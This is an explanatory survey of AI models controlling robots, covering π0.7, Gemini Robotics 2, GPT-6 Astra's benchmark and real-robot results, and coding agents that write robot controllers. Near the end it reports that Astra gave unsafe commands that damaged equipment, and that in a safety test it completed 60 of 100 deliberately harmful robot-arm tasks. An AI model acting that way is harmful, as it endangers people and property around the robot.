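It is debatable whether this counts as a new task, because similar appliances appeared in the videos of people and in datasets from other laboratories. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't say for certain which tasks are unseen in such varied data, since related skills may appear under another label or within another task. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that the origin of the movements doesn't matter to a user who wants a potato cooked.

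That is a fair answer for the user. Some evidence also suggests that π0.7 recombines skills. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data substantially hurt performance on several short, unfamiliar tasks, whereas removing a random fifth did not. To settle the air fryer case, the team would have to find and delete every recording of a similar appliance and retrain the model, which would be expensive.

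π0.7 produced the movements, but it needed a human coach to work out their order. Planning a sequence of steps is the part of the job most like programming. π0.7's success rate was also lower on unfamiliar tasks, at 60% to 80%, compared with more than 90% on many familiar ones.

### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind divides the work between separate models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced three of them on 30 July. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that controls the robot, including a humanoid's legs. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning") plans the steps and checks progress. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA for robots that can't rely on a network connection.

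One version of the main VLA, with the same weights throughout, controlled the Apollo 2 humanoid with two different kinds of hand and a pair of Franka arms with a gripper, as Humanoid.Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes. Utomo lists the success rates that DeepMind published:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
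| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka arms with gripper | Insert a part precisely | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

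The rates for the five-fingered hands are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If so, the trash bag and the dustpan differ by only three attempts, which could be luck, but the gap between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is much too wide for that. A language model can describe both jobs equally well, but screwing a bulb in requires keeping it aligned while turning it. Brooks would probably say that people do this largely by touch.

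The gripper did better than the hands almost everywhere in the table, but their tasks were too different to support Utomo's conclusion that extra joints made fine work worse. For example, nobody tried to tie a trash bag with the gripper. The robots are certainly slow. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, thinks they also learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

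Parada writes that the smaller model, On-Device 2, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), charts how success rose with more hours of data per task. On the SO101, a robot absent from the model's main training, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3%, and on the Dexmate it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%. The previous version ended at 6.7% and 33.3%. One set of weights can now be adapted to another machine much more easily, but the new version mostly failed with the least data, so it still needed training for each body. DeepMind also warns that it has limited ability to handle unfamiliar tasks or robots with many joints.

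ER 2 is more interesting for the comparison with software because it is built on a general model. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), that model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also writes code, and ER 2 outputs text. It can therefore plan in the same medium as a programming assistant. Google DeepMind says on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, that the planner and the VLA have specialist roles but "operate as one powerful and versatile system". That is a reasonable description of how the robot behaves, but it is a weaker claim to a single engine than Helix or π0.7 can make, since the planner passes instructions to a separate model that someone could replace.

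DeepMind did replace it, in a test of how well the planner directs whatever carries out its instructions. Utomo gives the scores for ER 2 and its predecessor:

| Carried out by | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A person operating a robot remotely | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

If DeepMind kept the VLA the same, the better planner alone raised the real robot's score by 11.4 points, which repeats SayCan's result with much newer models. The 14-point gap between the person and the VLA suggests that movement remains a serious weakness. The planner may account for some of that gap, though, because a person can make sense of a vague instruction that a VLA can't follow.

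DeepMind also compared ER 2 with general models. On ERQA, a set of questions about physical scenes, ER 2 scored 78.5%, Google's own Gemini 3.6 Flash 73.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 67.2%. ER 2 had a larger lead at judging how far a robot had got with its task, scoring 57.4% against 46.2% for the best general model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind chose the tests, and answering questions about a scene is easier than acting in it. Still, Gemini 3.6 Flash came within 5.5 percentage points of ER 2 on ERQA without any retraining for robots, and by the autumn another general model, GPT-6 Astra, was controlling robot arms itself.

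## GPT-6 Astra controlling robots directly

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that also writes software, in September 2026. Within weeks, several groups had connected it to robots and let it choose the movements. Language models had nearly always failed at this before. According to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026), Anthropic tested leading models on simulated tabletop tasks in July, and none completed more than 5.5% of them.

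A study from the RoboProbe project compares Astra with 40 trained robot policies. Its rules forbid putting a trained policy between the language model and the motors, or adjusting the language model's weights for the test. This makes the study the closest thing yet to a test of the strongest of the four claims, that a robot needs no training specific to its body.

### One turn of control

The main tests took place in RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms, a head camera and a camera on each wrist. Before each attempt, Astra receives the instruction, a description of the task and its scoring, and some facts about the robot, such as its reach and the height of the table. It then works in turns. Suppose it has to pick up a pair of scissors (the distances below are invented):

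1. The harness, which is the software that connects Astra to the robot, sends three colour images and the position, angle and opening of each gripper. It sends no depth measurements, so Astra has to estimate distances from the pictures.
2. Astra writes a note about what it sees, for instance that the scissors lie ahead of the right hand. It then names a new position for the right gripper, 20 centimetres further forward and 10 lower. Anything it doesn't mention stays as it is.
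3. Ordinary software checks the request. If the arm can't get there, Astra receives an error message and the robot doesn't move.
4. Otherwise the software works out which joint angles would put the gripper in that position, a calculation known as inverse kinematics, and plans a path. The arm runs at 25 hertz, so a two-second movement takes 50 steps.
5. The arm moves. The next message contains new images and the gripper's distance from the requested position, perhaps 20 millimetres, and Astra decides whether to correct it.

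Astra has no "pick up" command, so it must lower the gripper, close it and lift, usually over several turns. Each task allows up to 100 turns and a limited number of movement steps. All the text from earlier turns stays in Astra's input, but the harness removes images after two turns.

Shakey's fixed software included routines for driving and pushing. This software contains only the geometry of the arms, so far more of the skill has to come from the engine.

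### Ahead of 40 trained policies

Astra completed 472 of 2,100 attempts, 50 at each task. RoboDojo's ranking, which gives its five groups of tasks equal weight, puts Astra's success rate at 22.48%. The best of the 40 policies, DM0.5, had 19.34%. Using the same harness as Astra, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a success rate of only 0.88%, and DeepSeek-Flash had 1.92% in a smaller test, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's result.

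The average hides large differences between the groups:

| Group of tasks | Astra | DM0.5 | Best of the 40 policies in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (follow instructions given in words or pictures) | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Generalization (cope with changed objects and scenes) | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Long-horizon (many steps) | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
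| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |

Astra ranks first largely because of its score in the Open group. Without that group, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. Choosing the best of the 40 policies for each group would give an average of 24.3% across all five, slightly more than Astra's. This is roughly what Goldfeder and colleagues would predict for specialists competing with a generalist.

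Astra's results varied widely by task. It picked up a named object from among several in 84% of attempts. It completed an equation by choosing and placing the right symbol in 40% of attempts, which none of the 40 policies did. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could select the tile that matched its opponent's, but it failed all 50 attempts. The best trained policy succeeded in 90%. When building a tower, Astra sometimes knocked over the blocks already in place while reaching for the next one.

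This pattern fits Moravec's paradox, but it has exceptions. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60% of attempts, against less than 1% for any trained policy, and pushing a block that turns as it slides is more a physical problem than a linguistic one. Zhang and colleagues also warn that some failures may come from the harness. A model without depth measurements may miss a small hole even if it understands how tubes fit into racks, and a model that can only specify the next position can't describe a continuous movement such as stirring.

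The comparison with the policies isn't entirely even either, because Astra received written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring and the policies did not. Astra's score also comes from a single run of the benchmark.

Another of their experiments tested how well Astra copes when the robot's camera images or movements are altered. They chose eight arrangements of objects in which Astra reliably picked up the right one. With every camera image upside down, it still succeeded in all eight. When they reversed the coordinates, so that a position meant as forward was really backward, it succeeded in four. In one of those attempts, Astra wrote on its fifth turn that it had forward and backward the wrong way round, and changed its later movements. When each movement ended about ten centimetres off in a random direction, it succeeded in three.

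These are small numbers, and Astra had a hint because the reversed coordinates also appeared in the limits that the harness showed it. Still, Astra adjusted to an altered robot with its weights unchanged. Choi and colleagues' game model adjusted to an unfamiliar mouse scale in a similar way, but it first needed a sample of correct actions.

### Why the same benchmark gives 22%, 27% and 82%

By late October, two other groups had tested Astra on RoboDojo and reported higher scores. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reported 26.92%. A collaboration called the Joint Research Team reported 81.9%, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team got that score.

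| Study | Attempts | Help from demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,100 | None | 22.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 420 | Video frames, written steps and recorded movements | 26.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | 210 | Notes and programs that Astra made from demonstrations | 27.6% |
| Cai and colleagues, with ten times the steps | The same 210, continued | The same | 81.9% |

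The 22% result is zero-shot, meaning Astra had no training or worked examples for the tasks. The other two groups used in-context learning, putting examples or notes into Astra's input without changing its weights.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the harness. They gave Astra the position and optical properties of each camera, told it to estimate an object's depth before reaching for it, and let it retrieve images from earlier in the attempt. Access to earlier images probably helped with the memory tasks, where Astra succeeded in 57% of attempts, compared with 39% in the RoboProbe study. But they changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. With only 420 attempts, chance could also move the overall rate by about four percentage points either way, which is almost the whole difference between the two studies.

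The evidence on demonstrations is contradictory. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration of each task and its success rate fell, from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and recorded positions, and to 12.9% with a written account. In a separate test on a benchmark called LIBERO-Plus, Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite:

| What Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 64% |
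| First and last images only | 46% |
| A series of images | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Images and recorded movements | 82% |
| Images, written steps and recorded movements | 86% |

Each rate comes from 50 attempts. The written steps helped Astra find the right approach to an object, and the recorded movements helped with awkward approaches. For example, without a demonstration, Astra kept reaching down for a mug and hitting the open door of a microwave. After seeing recorded movements, it tilted the arm and got the mug into the microwave. In RoboDojo, Zhang and colleagues showed Astra the objects in one arrangement and tested it on another, so it may have copied positions that no longer fitted. They mention this possibility but didn't test it.

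Astra's success rate jumped to 82% mainly because it was allowed more steps. RoboDojo normally stops an attempt after 200 to 1,900 steps, depending on the task. Cai and colleagues recorded whether Astra had succeeded by then and, if the attempt was still going, let it continue to ten times the limit. Successes rose from 58 to 172 out of 210. Demonstrations can explain little of the increase, because Astra had the same notes before and after the usual limit.

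Precision changed most, with the success rate rising from 15% to 87.5%. Astra failed to fasten screws in all five attempts under the usual limit but succeeded in three of the five with more time. It seems to have known what to do but needed many small corrections to do it. The split between understanding and precision in the RoboProbe study therefore looks partly like a split between tasks Astra can finish quickly and tasks it can finish only by trying repeatedly.

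More steps don't help when a mistake can't be undone. Astra poured liquid into a cup in three of five attempts under the usual step limit, and in three of five with ten times as many steps. In one failure, the cup tipped over early and Astra set it upright, but the liquid had already spilled onto the table.

The 82% is not directly comparable with DM0.5's 19%, because nobody in these studies gave the trained policies ten times as many steps. Extra steps might help them too, although a policy that has learned only one way to insert a tube may keep repeating it. Under the usual step limit, Astra's lead over trained policies lasted little more than a month. Cai and colleagues list a trained policy called Awomo-0.5 at about 30%, slightly above Astra's 27.6% with demonstrations.

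The extended limit produced many more successes at almost the same cost each, but few people would pay that much for one small chore. An average attempt used 12.5 million tokens and 55 minutes of computation under the usual limit, and 38.6 million tokens and more than three and a half hours under the extended one. Cai and colleagues estimate a cost of about a dollar per million tokens. Excluding the cost of studying the demonstrations, this works out at $45 per success under the usual limit and $47 under the extended one.

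### How much the harness matters

In a separate set of tests without demonstrations, Cai and colleagues changed only the kind of command that Astra could give. It succeeded 15.6% of the time when it specified gripper positions, 18.1% when it specified a direction and a distance, and 9.7% when it had to set the joint angles itself. Letting it plan one to four movements per turn raised the rate to 20.0% and used less than half as many tokens as planning one at a time.

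Changing the command format can double Astra's success rate with the same weights and the same robot. The fixed software helps by converting positions in the room to angles of the elbow and wrist, so Astra doesn't have to. The strongest claim explicitly allows fixed controllers, and a defender of the single engine can fairly reply that this conversion is ordinary geometry, which engineers have long known how to program, and that nothing in it was learned.

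Cai and colleagues also paired Astra with π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7 that they had fine-tuned on RoboDojo, and varied how the two worked together:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
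| Astra alone, with demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, with demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

SayCan and Gemini Robotics 2 divide the work as in the second row, but here that arrangement did no better than the controller alone. Performance improved when π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted, changed or rejected each one before the arm moved.

The last two rows suggest that Astra doesn't already contain everything a robot needs. Adding a small trained policy that succeeds 7% of the time on its own raised Astra's success rate by more than 24 percentage points. The policy must have supplied something about movement that Astra lacked even with demonstrations. The best arrangement under the usual step limit therefore had two engines, one of them trained for the robot.

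### Other robots, hands and touch

Cai and colleagues tested Astra on twelve benchmarks in total. Most of them gave it demonstrations to study, as on RoboDojo. A selection shows how uneven the results were:

| Benchmark | Best published result | Astra, usual limit | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long, chains of tabletop tasks | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| DexJoCo, tasks with many-jointed hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
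| Bench2Dex, two-handed tasks with many-jointed hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| RoboLab, varied tabletop tasks, no demonstrations | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| BEHAVIOR, long household chores | 14.8% | 37.0% | Not tested |
| LHPR-VLN, long routes through buildings | 5.3% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

RoboLab is the most useful of these for judging the abilities Astra already had, since Astra was given no demonstrations there and still beat every listed policy. Extra steps barely helped on the long routes because Astra lost track of its plan and wandered.

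Astra's results with many-jointed hands depend heavily on the help it gets. With demonstrations and programs of its own, it nearly doubled the best published result on DexJoCo. But on RoboCasa GR1, a set of tasks for a humanoid with similar hands, Zhou and colleagues measured only 19% for Astra, compared with 60.5% for OpenWAM-α, a trained policy. In one failure, Astra's hand brushed a drawer it had just opened and pushed it nearly shut.

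Zhou and colleagues also tested touch, which Brooks considers essential for dexterity. They used five simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle on a shelf, with 100 attempts under each condition. With cameras alone, Astra succeeded 14% of the time. Adding pictures from touch sensors in the gripper raised this to 30%, and adding the measured forces as text raised it to 50%. In one case, Astra detected a sharp rise in force, backed away, corrected its angle and tried again.

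Brooks was evidently right that touch matters. He says machine learning depends on having data in a suitable form, but for a language model that form may be a few numbers in a sentence. Astra could use those numbers without anyone collecting a large set of touch recordings for this purpose. However, the sensors were simulated and measured simple forces along three directions, and Astra still failed half the time.

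### Eight real robots

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on physical robots, but stopped after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept recordings of 33 attempts at 12 tasks. One attempt, at stacking bowls, succeeded completely. On the 18 physical tasks that accompany RoboDojo's simulated ones, OpenWAM-α had succeeded 24.4% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Astra's attempts are just the ones whose recordings were kept, but they give little reason to expect Astra's lead in simulation to carry over to physical robots.

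Cai and colleagues got further. They connected Astra to eight robot configurations: three single arms, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair with five-fingered hands, two arms on wheeled bases and a Unitree G1 humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations this time, but people wrote it a description of each robot, including its joint limits, camera positions and safety rules, and sometimes advice such as where to grasp an object. It normally had an hour per attempt, with an operator ready to press an emergency stop.

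| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Humanoid picks up an object and drops it | 2 of 3 |
| Humanoid turns, walks to a place and stops | 3 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with one of the single arms | 2 of 4 |
| Searching rooms with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The first row strongly supports shared weights, because the same network ran all of these robots without any training on them. Gemini Robotics 2 also runs several bodies with one set of weights, but DeepMind trained it to do so. The last row is equally clear evidence against shared weights. Astra had plugged in the simulated charger in all five attempts when it had demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps, but it had neither here.

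A physical robot can rarely be run for that many tries, because its joints can collide and its parts can overheat, neither of which can happen in simulation. On one arm, two of three attempts at the plug ended when a joint collision set off a fault. Astra had to stop using one of the hands after repeated grasps heated a finger to 62°C. Both attempts to collect flowers with a wheeled robot ended because its torso overheated.

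In one task, Astra solved a problem that has more to do with reasoning than with movement. A robot holding a flower stem from above can't see the mouth of the vase through the wrist camera on that arm. With only one arm, Astra never saw the opening and dropped the flower beside the vase, but with two, it moved the free arm until its camera faced the opening and then put the flower in. People who operate robots remotely usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings contain few examples of using a free arm's camera this way. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra do something similar in simulation, but their instructions had recommended using an idle camera, so they don't claim that Astra found the method on its own.

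Astra still depended on other sources for knowledge about each robot's body. With the pair of five-fingered hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp a toy. After a person wrote scripts for the finger movements, it succeeded three times out of three. The humanoid relied on its maker's software to walk and keep its balance. If that software used a trained network, as Figure's Helix 02 does, the walking test doesn't satisfy the strongest claim. In other cases, Astra's instructions contained the knowledge that a VLA stores in its weights. Instructions are much easier to change than weights, which suits a single engine well, but an expert has to know the robot before Astra can use it. For one wheeled robot, Astra wrote the robot's description itself after reading the manuals and checking the sensors, which suggests that it could take over part of the expert's job.

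Results from other tests on real robots are also mixed. Zhou and colleagues report a 40% success rate without demonstrations. Astra was reliable at basic picking and placing but failed every attempt at some more constrained tasks. Robocurve, a group that evaluates robots, published good results when Astra was released, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it used a small set of tasks it had chosen itself. Cai and colleagues cite evaluations, including later ones by Robocurve and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, that found unreliable performance, long execution times and high costs. They also mention a safety test in which Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful tasks with a robot arm and refused only two.

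### Ten seconds of thought

RoboDojo pauses while Astra decides what to do, but in a real kitchen events would continue. If a decision takes ten seconds, a 25-hertz controller runs 250 steps in that time, which is more than the entire step limit of RoboDojo's shortest tasks. Meanwhile, the robot either stands still or continues with its previous command. Under the usual limits, the arms move for 8 to 76 seconds per attempt, while Astra's computation takes 55 minutes on average, at least 40 times as long.

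Many useful tasks can tolerate this delay. A cup on a counter, a drawer, a book or a pile of toys will still be there in ten seconds. The robot can also wait between reaching the dishwasher and letting go of the cup, as long as its grip holds. Cai and colleagues' results with rigid objects came from tasks like these, where nothing moved unless the robot moved it.

A ten-second delay is far too long when objects move on their own. A cup dropped from one metre hits the floor in less than half a second, or about 11 steps. An object on a conveyor belt moving at ten centimetres a second travels a metre before Astra reacts. In the RoboProbe study, Astra picked a remembered object from a conveyor in 62% of attempts, but only because the belt stopped while Astra was processing. Pouring, catching and balancing also require faster reactions.

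Cai and colleagues built a simulated apartment in which time keeps running. Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. It made the decision in eight seconds but did not turn the burner off until about 90 seconds after the egg set, and by then the egg had charred. In another attempt, it opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, turned its attention to a bowl of fruit, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. The egg charred because Astra was too slow, but a faster model could still have forgotten the door.

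If Astra could plan half a second of movement at a time, as π0.7 does, it would have to produce each plan within half a second to control an arm well. It would need to be 20 times faster than in the example, rather than 250 times. Until it can do that, quick reactions need a second controller.

### Did Astra learn from robot recordings?

How strongly these results support a single engine depends partly on Astra's training data. If OpenAI trained it only on text, code, pictures and ordinary video, then a model with no experience of controlling robots beat 40 policies built for that purpose. That would be much stronger evidence for a single engine than any earlier result. If the data included a large number of robot recordings, Astra is more like a much bigger Gato, and its success mainly shows that one network can learn both skills.

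The experiments can't determine which is true, because outside researchers have no access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues describe contamination by benchmark-related material as "unquantified rather than ruled out". OpenAI has had its own robotics team, so it could have had recordings to train on.

It seems unlikely that Astra simply memorised RoboDojo, because the benchmark's paper appeared only about two months before Astra did. Without help, Astra also did well on the Open tasks, which come without demonstrations, and badly on the precision tasks, which come with plenty. A model that had memorised the demonstrations should have done the reverse. Memorisation is more of a concern with LIBERO, because its demonstrations have been public since 2023 and Astra's scores on its successors are close to perfect.

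General experience of robots is much harder to rule out as an explanation. A model trained on thousands of hours of data from other robot arms might also be able to approach an object and cope with eight unfamiliar robots, yet still fail to insert a plug. The low score for joint angles doesn't rule this out either, since many robot datasets record gripper positions instead.

GPT-5.5 is also a general model that can write code, but it succeeded in less than 1% of attempts with the same harness, so skill at programming is not enough to control an arm. OpenAI changed something between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra that made this control possible. The change could have been better judgement of distances in images, better use of feedback over many turns, or robot data.

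Whether Astra was trained on other robot arms matters little to the claim of shared weights, because the same network writes programs and selects the robot's movements. It does matter to the strongest claim, that nothing in the network's weights was learned for controlling a body. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra had no training on the particular arms in these tests, but if it learned from other arms, the strongest claim is false.

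A laboratory that controls its own training data could settle whether robot recordings matter by training two versions of a general model, one with the recordings and one without, and running both through Zhang and colleagues' harness. A third version, trained without code, would test whether learning to program helps a model control robots. Training three models large enough for a useful comparison would be extremely expensive. OpenAI could, at no cost, publish what training data it used, which would show whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on robot recordings.

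## Coding agents that write their own robot controllers

GPT-6 Astra controlled its robots one movement at a time and paused to think before each. A language model can also write a program that makes the movements. The robot then moves at its own speed, and the model only has to judge the result. Most work of this kind dates from 2026, and it rests on a simple argument for a single engine:

1. A robot controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands.
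2. Coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise programs, are good at producing programs.
3. They should therefore be good at producing robot controllers.

The first step is true almost by definition, and few programmers would now dispute the second. The conclusion is less certain, because some programs are much harder to get right than others, and a failed grasp is harder to diagnose than a failed software test.

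### From Code as Policies to CaP-X

In 2022, Google researchers built Code as Policies, a system in which a language model writes programs that control a robot. SayCan, from the same year, could only pick the next skill from a fixed list, but a program can also do arithmetic, check conditions and repeat steps. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that once such a program starts, its code determines what the robot does next, and the model cannot change that until the program ends.

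How well a coding agent controls a robot depends heavily on its primitives, which are the ready-made functions its program can call. A model might clear a table in three lines of code if one primitive picks up any named object, but it has to work out each grasp itself if the primitives only move the gripper and outline objects in an image. *CaP-X* (2026) introduced a set of tests that vary how much the primitives do and how the agent interacts with the robot. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, the models did badly without human-designed, higher-level primitives.

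The project's own agent, CaP-Agent0, narrowed the gap. It generates nine candidate programs at once, from a single model or from three different ones, and a supervising agent combines them into one program. Using only low-level primitives, CaP-Agent0 matched or beat human-written code on four tasks.

*Robotics Harness Optimization* reports on its project page that a coding agent working in a single turn solved 30% of the test tasks, however long it was allowed to think. The same model and tools solved 70% in a loop that tested collections of programs, kept the better ones and revised them. This fits the argument for a single engine quite well, since human programmers also get most of their code to work by running it and fixing what fails.

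### One decision for a whole motion

Suppose the robot has to put a cup upside down in a dishwasher rack. A coding agent could write the following tool once, then call it with a particular cup and a particular slot:

```text
put_in_rack(cup, slot):
    move gripper to the side of the cup and close it
    if the fingers met:
        return "missed the cup"
    lift 20 cm and turn the cup upside down
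    move to 10 cm above the slot
    repeat at most 50 times, until the force on the fingers changes:
        lower 2 mm
    open gripper and lift 10 cm
    return "done"
```

If the model directed the final descent itself and took ten seconds for each of the 50 steps, lowering the cup would take more than eight minutes. A program that checks the force 50 times a second can do it in one second. It also detects contact almost at once, which removes part of the delay that made Astra char the egg. But it can only react to events its author anticipated. If the cup slips while the arm is swinging towards the rack, this program will lower an empty gripper, open it and return "done".

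Ge and colleagues therefore divide the work between two agents. A programming agent writes tools like this one and tests them. An execution agent looks at the scene, calls a tool, and looks again when the tool has finished. They compared this arrangement with two others on five RoboDojo tasks, with five attempts at each task:

| How the agent controls the arms | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of four models |
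|---|---|---|---|
| One gripper position at a time | 16% | 32% | 18% |
| A program that it writes in advance, using the tools | 24% | 24% | Not tested |
| One tool at a time | 52% | 60% | 53% |

The four models together succeeded 18 times in 100 attempts with single positions and 53 times with tools. Thirty of the 35 extra successes came from two tasks, swapping blocks and pouring balls into a vase, and the tools included procedures made for them. On folding clothes and stacking blocks, the models succeeded 16 times out of 40 both with single positions and with tools.

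Even with the special tools, Astra and Opus 5.5 evidently still had to make the decisions between motions. Programs that the two models wrote in advance, which could call the same tools, swapped the blocks in only one attempt out of ten. When the models could look again after each tool call, they succeeded in nine out of ten.

A person who chose the tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so the tools were sufficient for most of the tasks. Many of the models' failures must therefore have come from calling the wrong tool or aiming it at the wrong place.

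### Code against single commands

In Ge's system, another agent had prepared the tools beforehand. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested having Astra write code during the task. It compared two agents that used Astra and the same primitives. One called the primitives one at a time, and the other wrote short Python programs that combined them.

Across 700 simulated tasks, the programs raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.7%. Of the tasks that only one agent solved, the code-writing agent solved 96 and the other agent solved 36, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On tasks that both solved, the programs halved the number of calls to the model, cut the model's input by 65%, and reduced the average cost from $1.63 to $0.74.

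In one attempt, a single program replaced four calls. It calculated the height of a bowl's base from a map of the scene, lowered the bowl, let go and checked whether the task was complete, then returned five lines of text and no pictures. In another attempt, both agents dropped a moka pot. The code-writing agent fitted a flat plane to the measured points on the pot's lid, used the plane to turn the pot upright and set it on the burner. Fitting a plane to points is a routine calculation in data analysis, so this is a small but clear example of a software skill solving a physical problem.

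NVIDIA's Astranomy study found nearly the same gain on RoboLab-120, another set of simulated tasks. Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it issued moves directly and 74.8% when it worked in a persistent coding session.

Most of Si's results don't isolate Astra's own ability to control a robot, because the primitives included trained VLAs such as π0.5. On RoboDojo, however, Si and colleagues used no VLA and no demonstrations, and Astra's programs succeeded 51.6% of the time, more than twice the 22.5% it achieved when it chose each gripper position itself. The programs relied on a small library of geometric functions written by the researchers.

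### Programs that run without the model

In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program for each of eight tasks on a pair of real robot arms with three cameras. It ran each program, studied what went wrong and revised it. It could also request demonstrations and experiment in simulation. The final test ran each program 30 times, with no further changes and without the model. EconoTimes reports a 92.1% success rate in *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026).

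One of the tasks was inserting a charger into a socket. When Astra directed real arms itself, it had failed all 11 attempts at inserting a plug. The comparison is rough because the robots were different and Astra had no demonstrations, but the large gap suggests that a tested program is much better for precise work than a series of separate decisions.

This result seems to conflict with Ge's, where programs written in advance succeeded only 24% of the time. The most likely explanation is practice, since Opus 5.5 had revised the *ACE-CaP-0* programs after seeing them run on the same platform and could ask to see how a person would do the task.

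In these 240 trials, a program that Opus 5.5 had written beforehand decided what the arms did, so strictly speaking the model was the robot's engineer and not its cognitive engine. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a charger plugged in. It matters more in a kitchen, where the next task is often new, because a frozen program does one job and the model needs time and a robot to practise on before it can write another.

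In June 2026 NVIDIA gave coding agents a larger share of the engineering with its ENPIRE system. The agents improved robot policies by testing them on real hardware, on tasks such as installing graphics cards in motherboards and cutting zip ties. TweakTown names three agents: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. Each developed its own algorithms and kept whatever raised the success rate. They shared their work through Git, which programmers use to track versions.

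A single agent took nearly five hours to solve a task. Eight agents working in parallel took about two hours, which is only about two and a half times as fast. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* explains that the robots often sat idle while the agents read logs, wrote code, debugged or waited for the language model. Larger teams also spent more of their time summarising one another's ideas. These delays are familiar in software projects, and they suggest that faster coding agents would also speed up this kind of robotics.

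### Harness or model?

If new code around a model can double its success rate, the harness may deserve much of the credit people give the model. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by improving the RoboProbe harness step by step while keeping the model, Astra, the same. The test used 111 attempts across all 42 RoboDojo tasks. Its scores give partial credit, so they are higher than success rates.

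| Change, on top of those above it | Score | Minimum cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| RoboProbe harness | 29.7 | Not reported |
| Keep every image from the attempt | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Stop each motion after 20 steps and look again | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Add the robot's own grip readings | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Add depth estimated from the colour images | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Let Astra calculate positions in code, with no cap on decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

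The 20-step limit helped because the planning software occasionally swung the arm wildly across the table, and under the original harness Astra saw nothing until the swing was over. The first two changes brought the score for precision tasks close to that of DM0.5, the best trained policy when Astra was first tested. The harness had therefore caused some of the clumsiness that Zhang and colleagues measured, as they had suspected.

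The last change made the largest difference, but it combined two things, code and an unlimited number of decisions. The code converts a point in a picture into a position in the room. For a simple camera,

$$X = \frac{(u - u_0)\,Z}{f}$$

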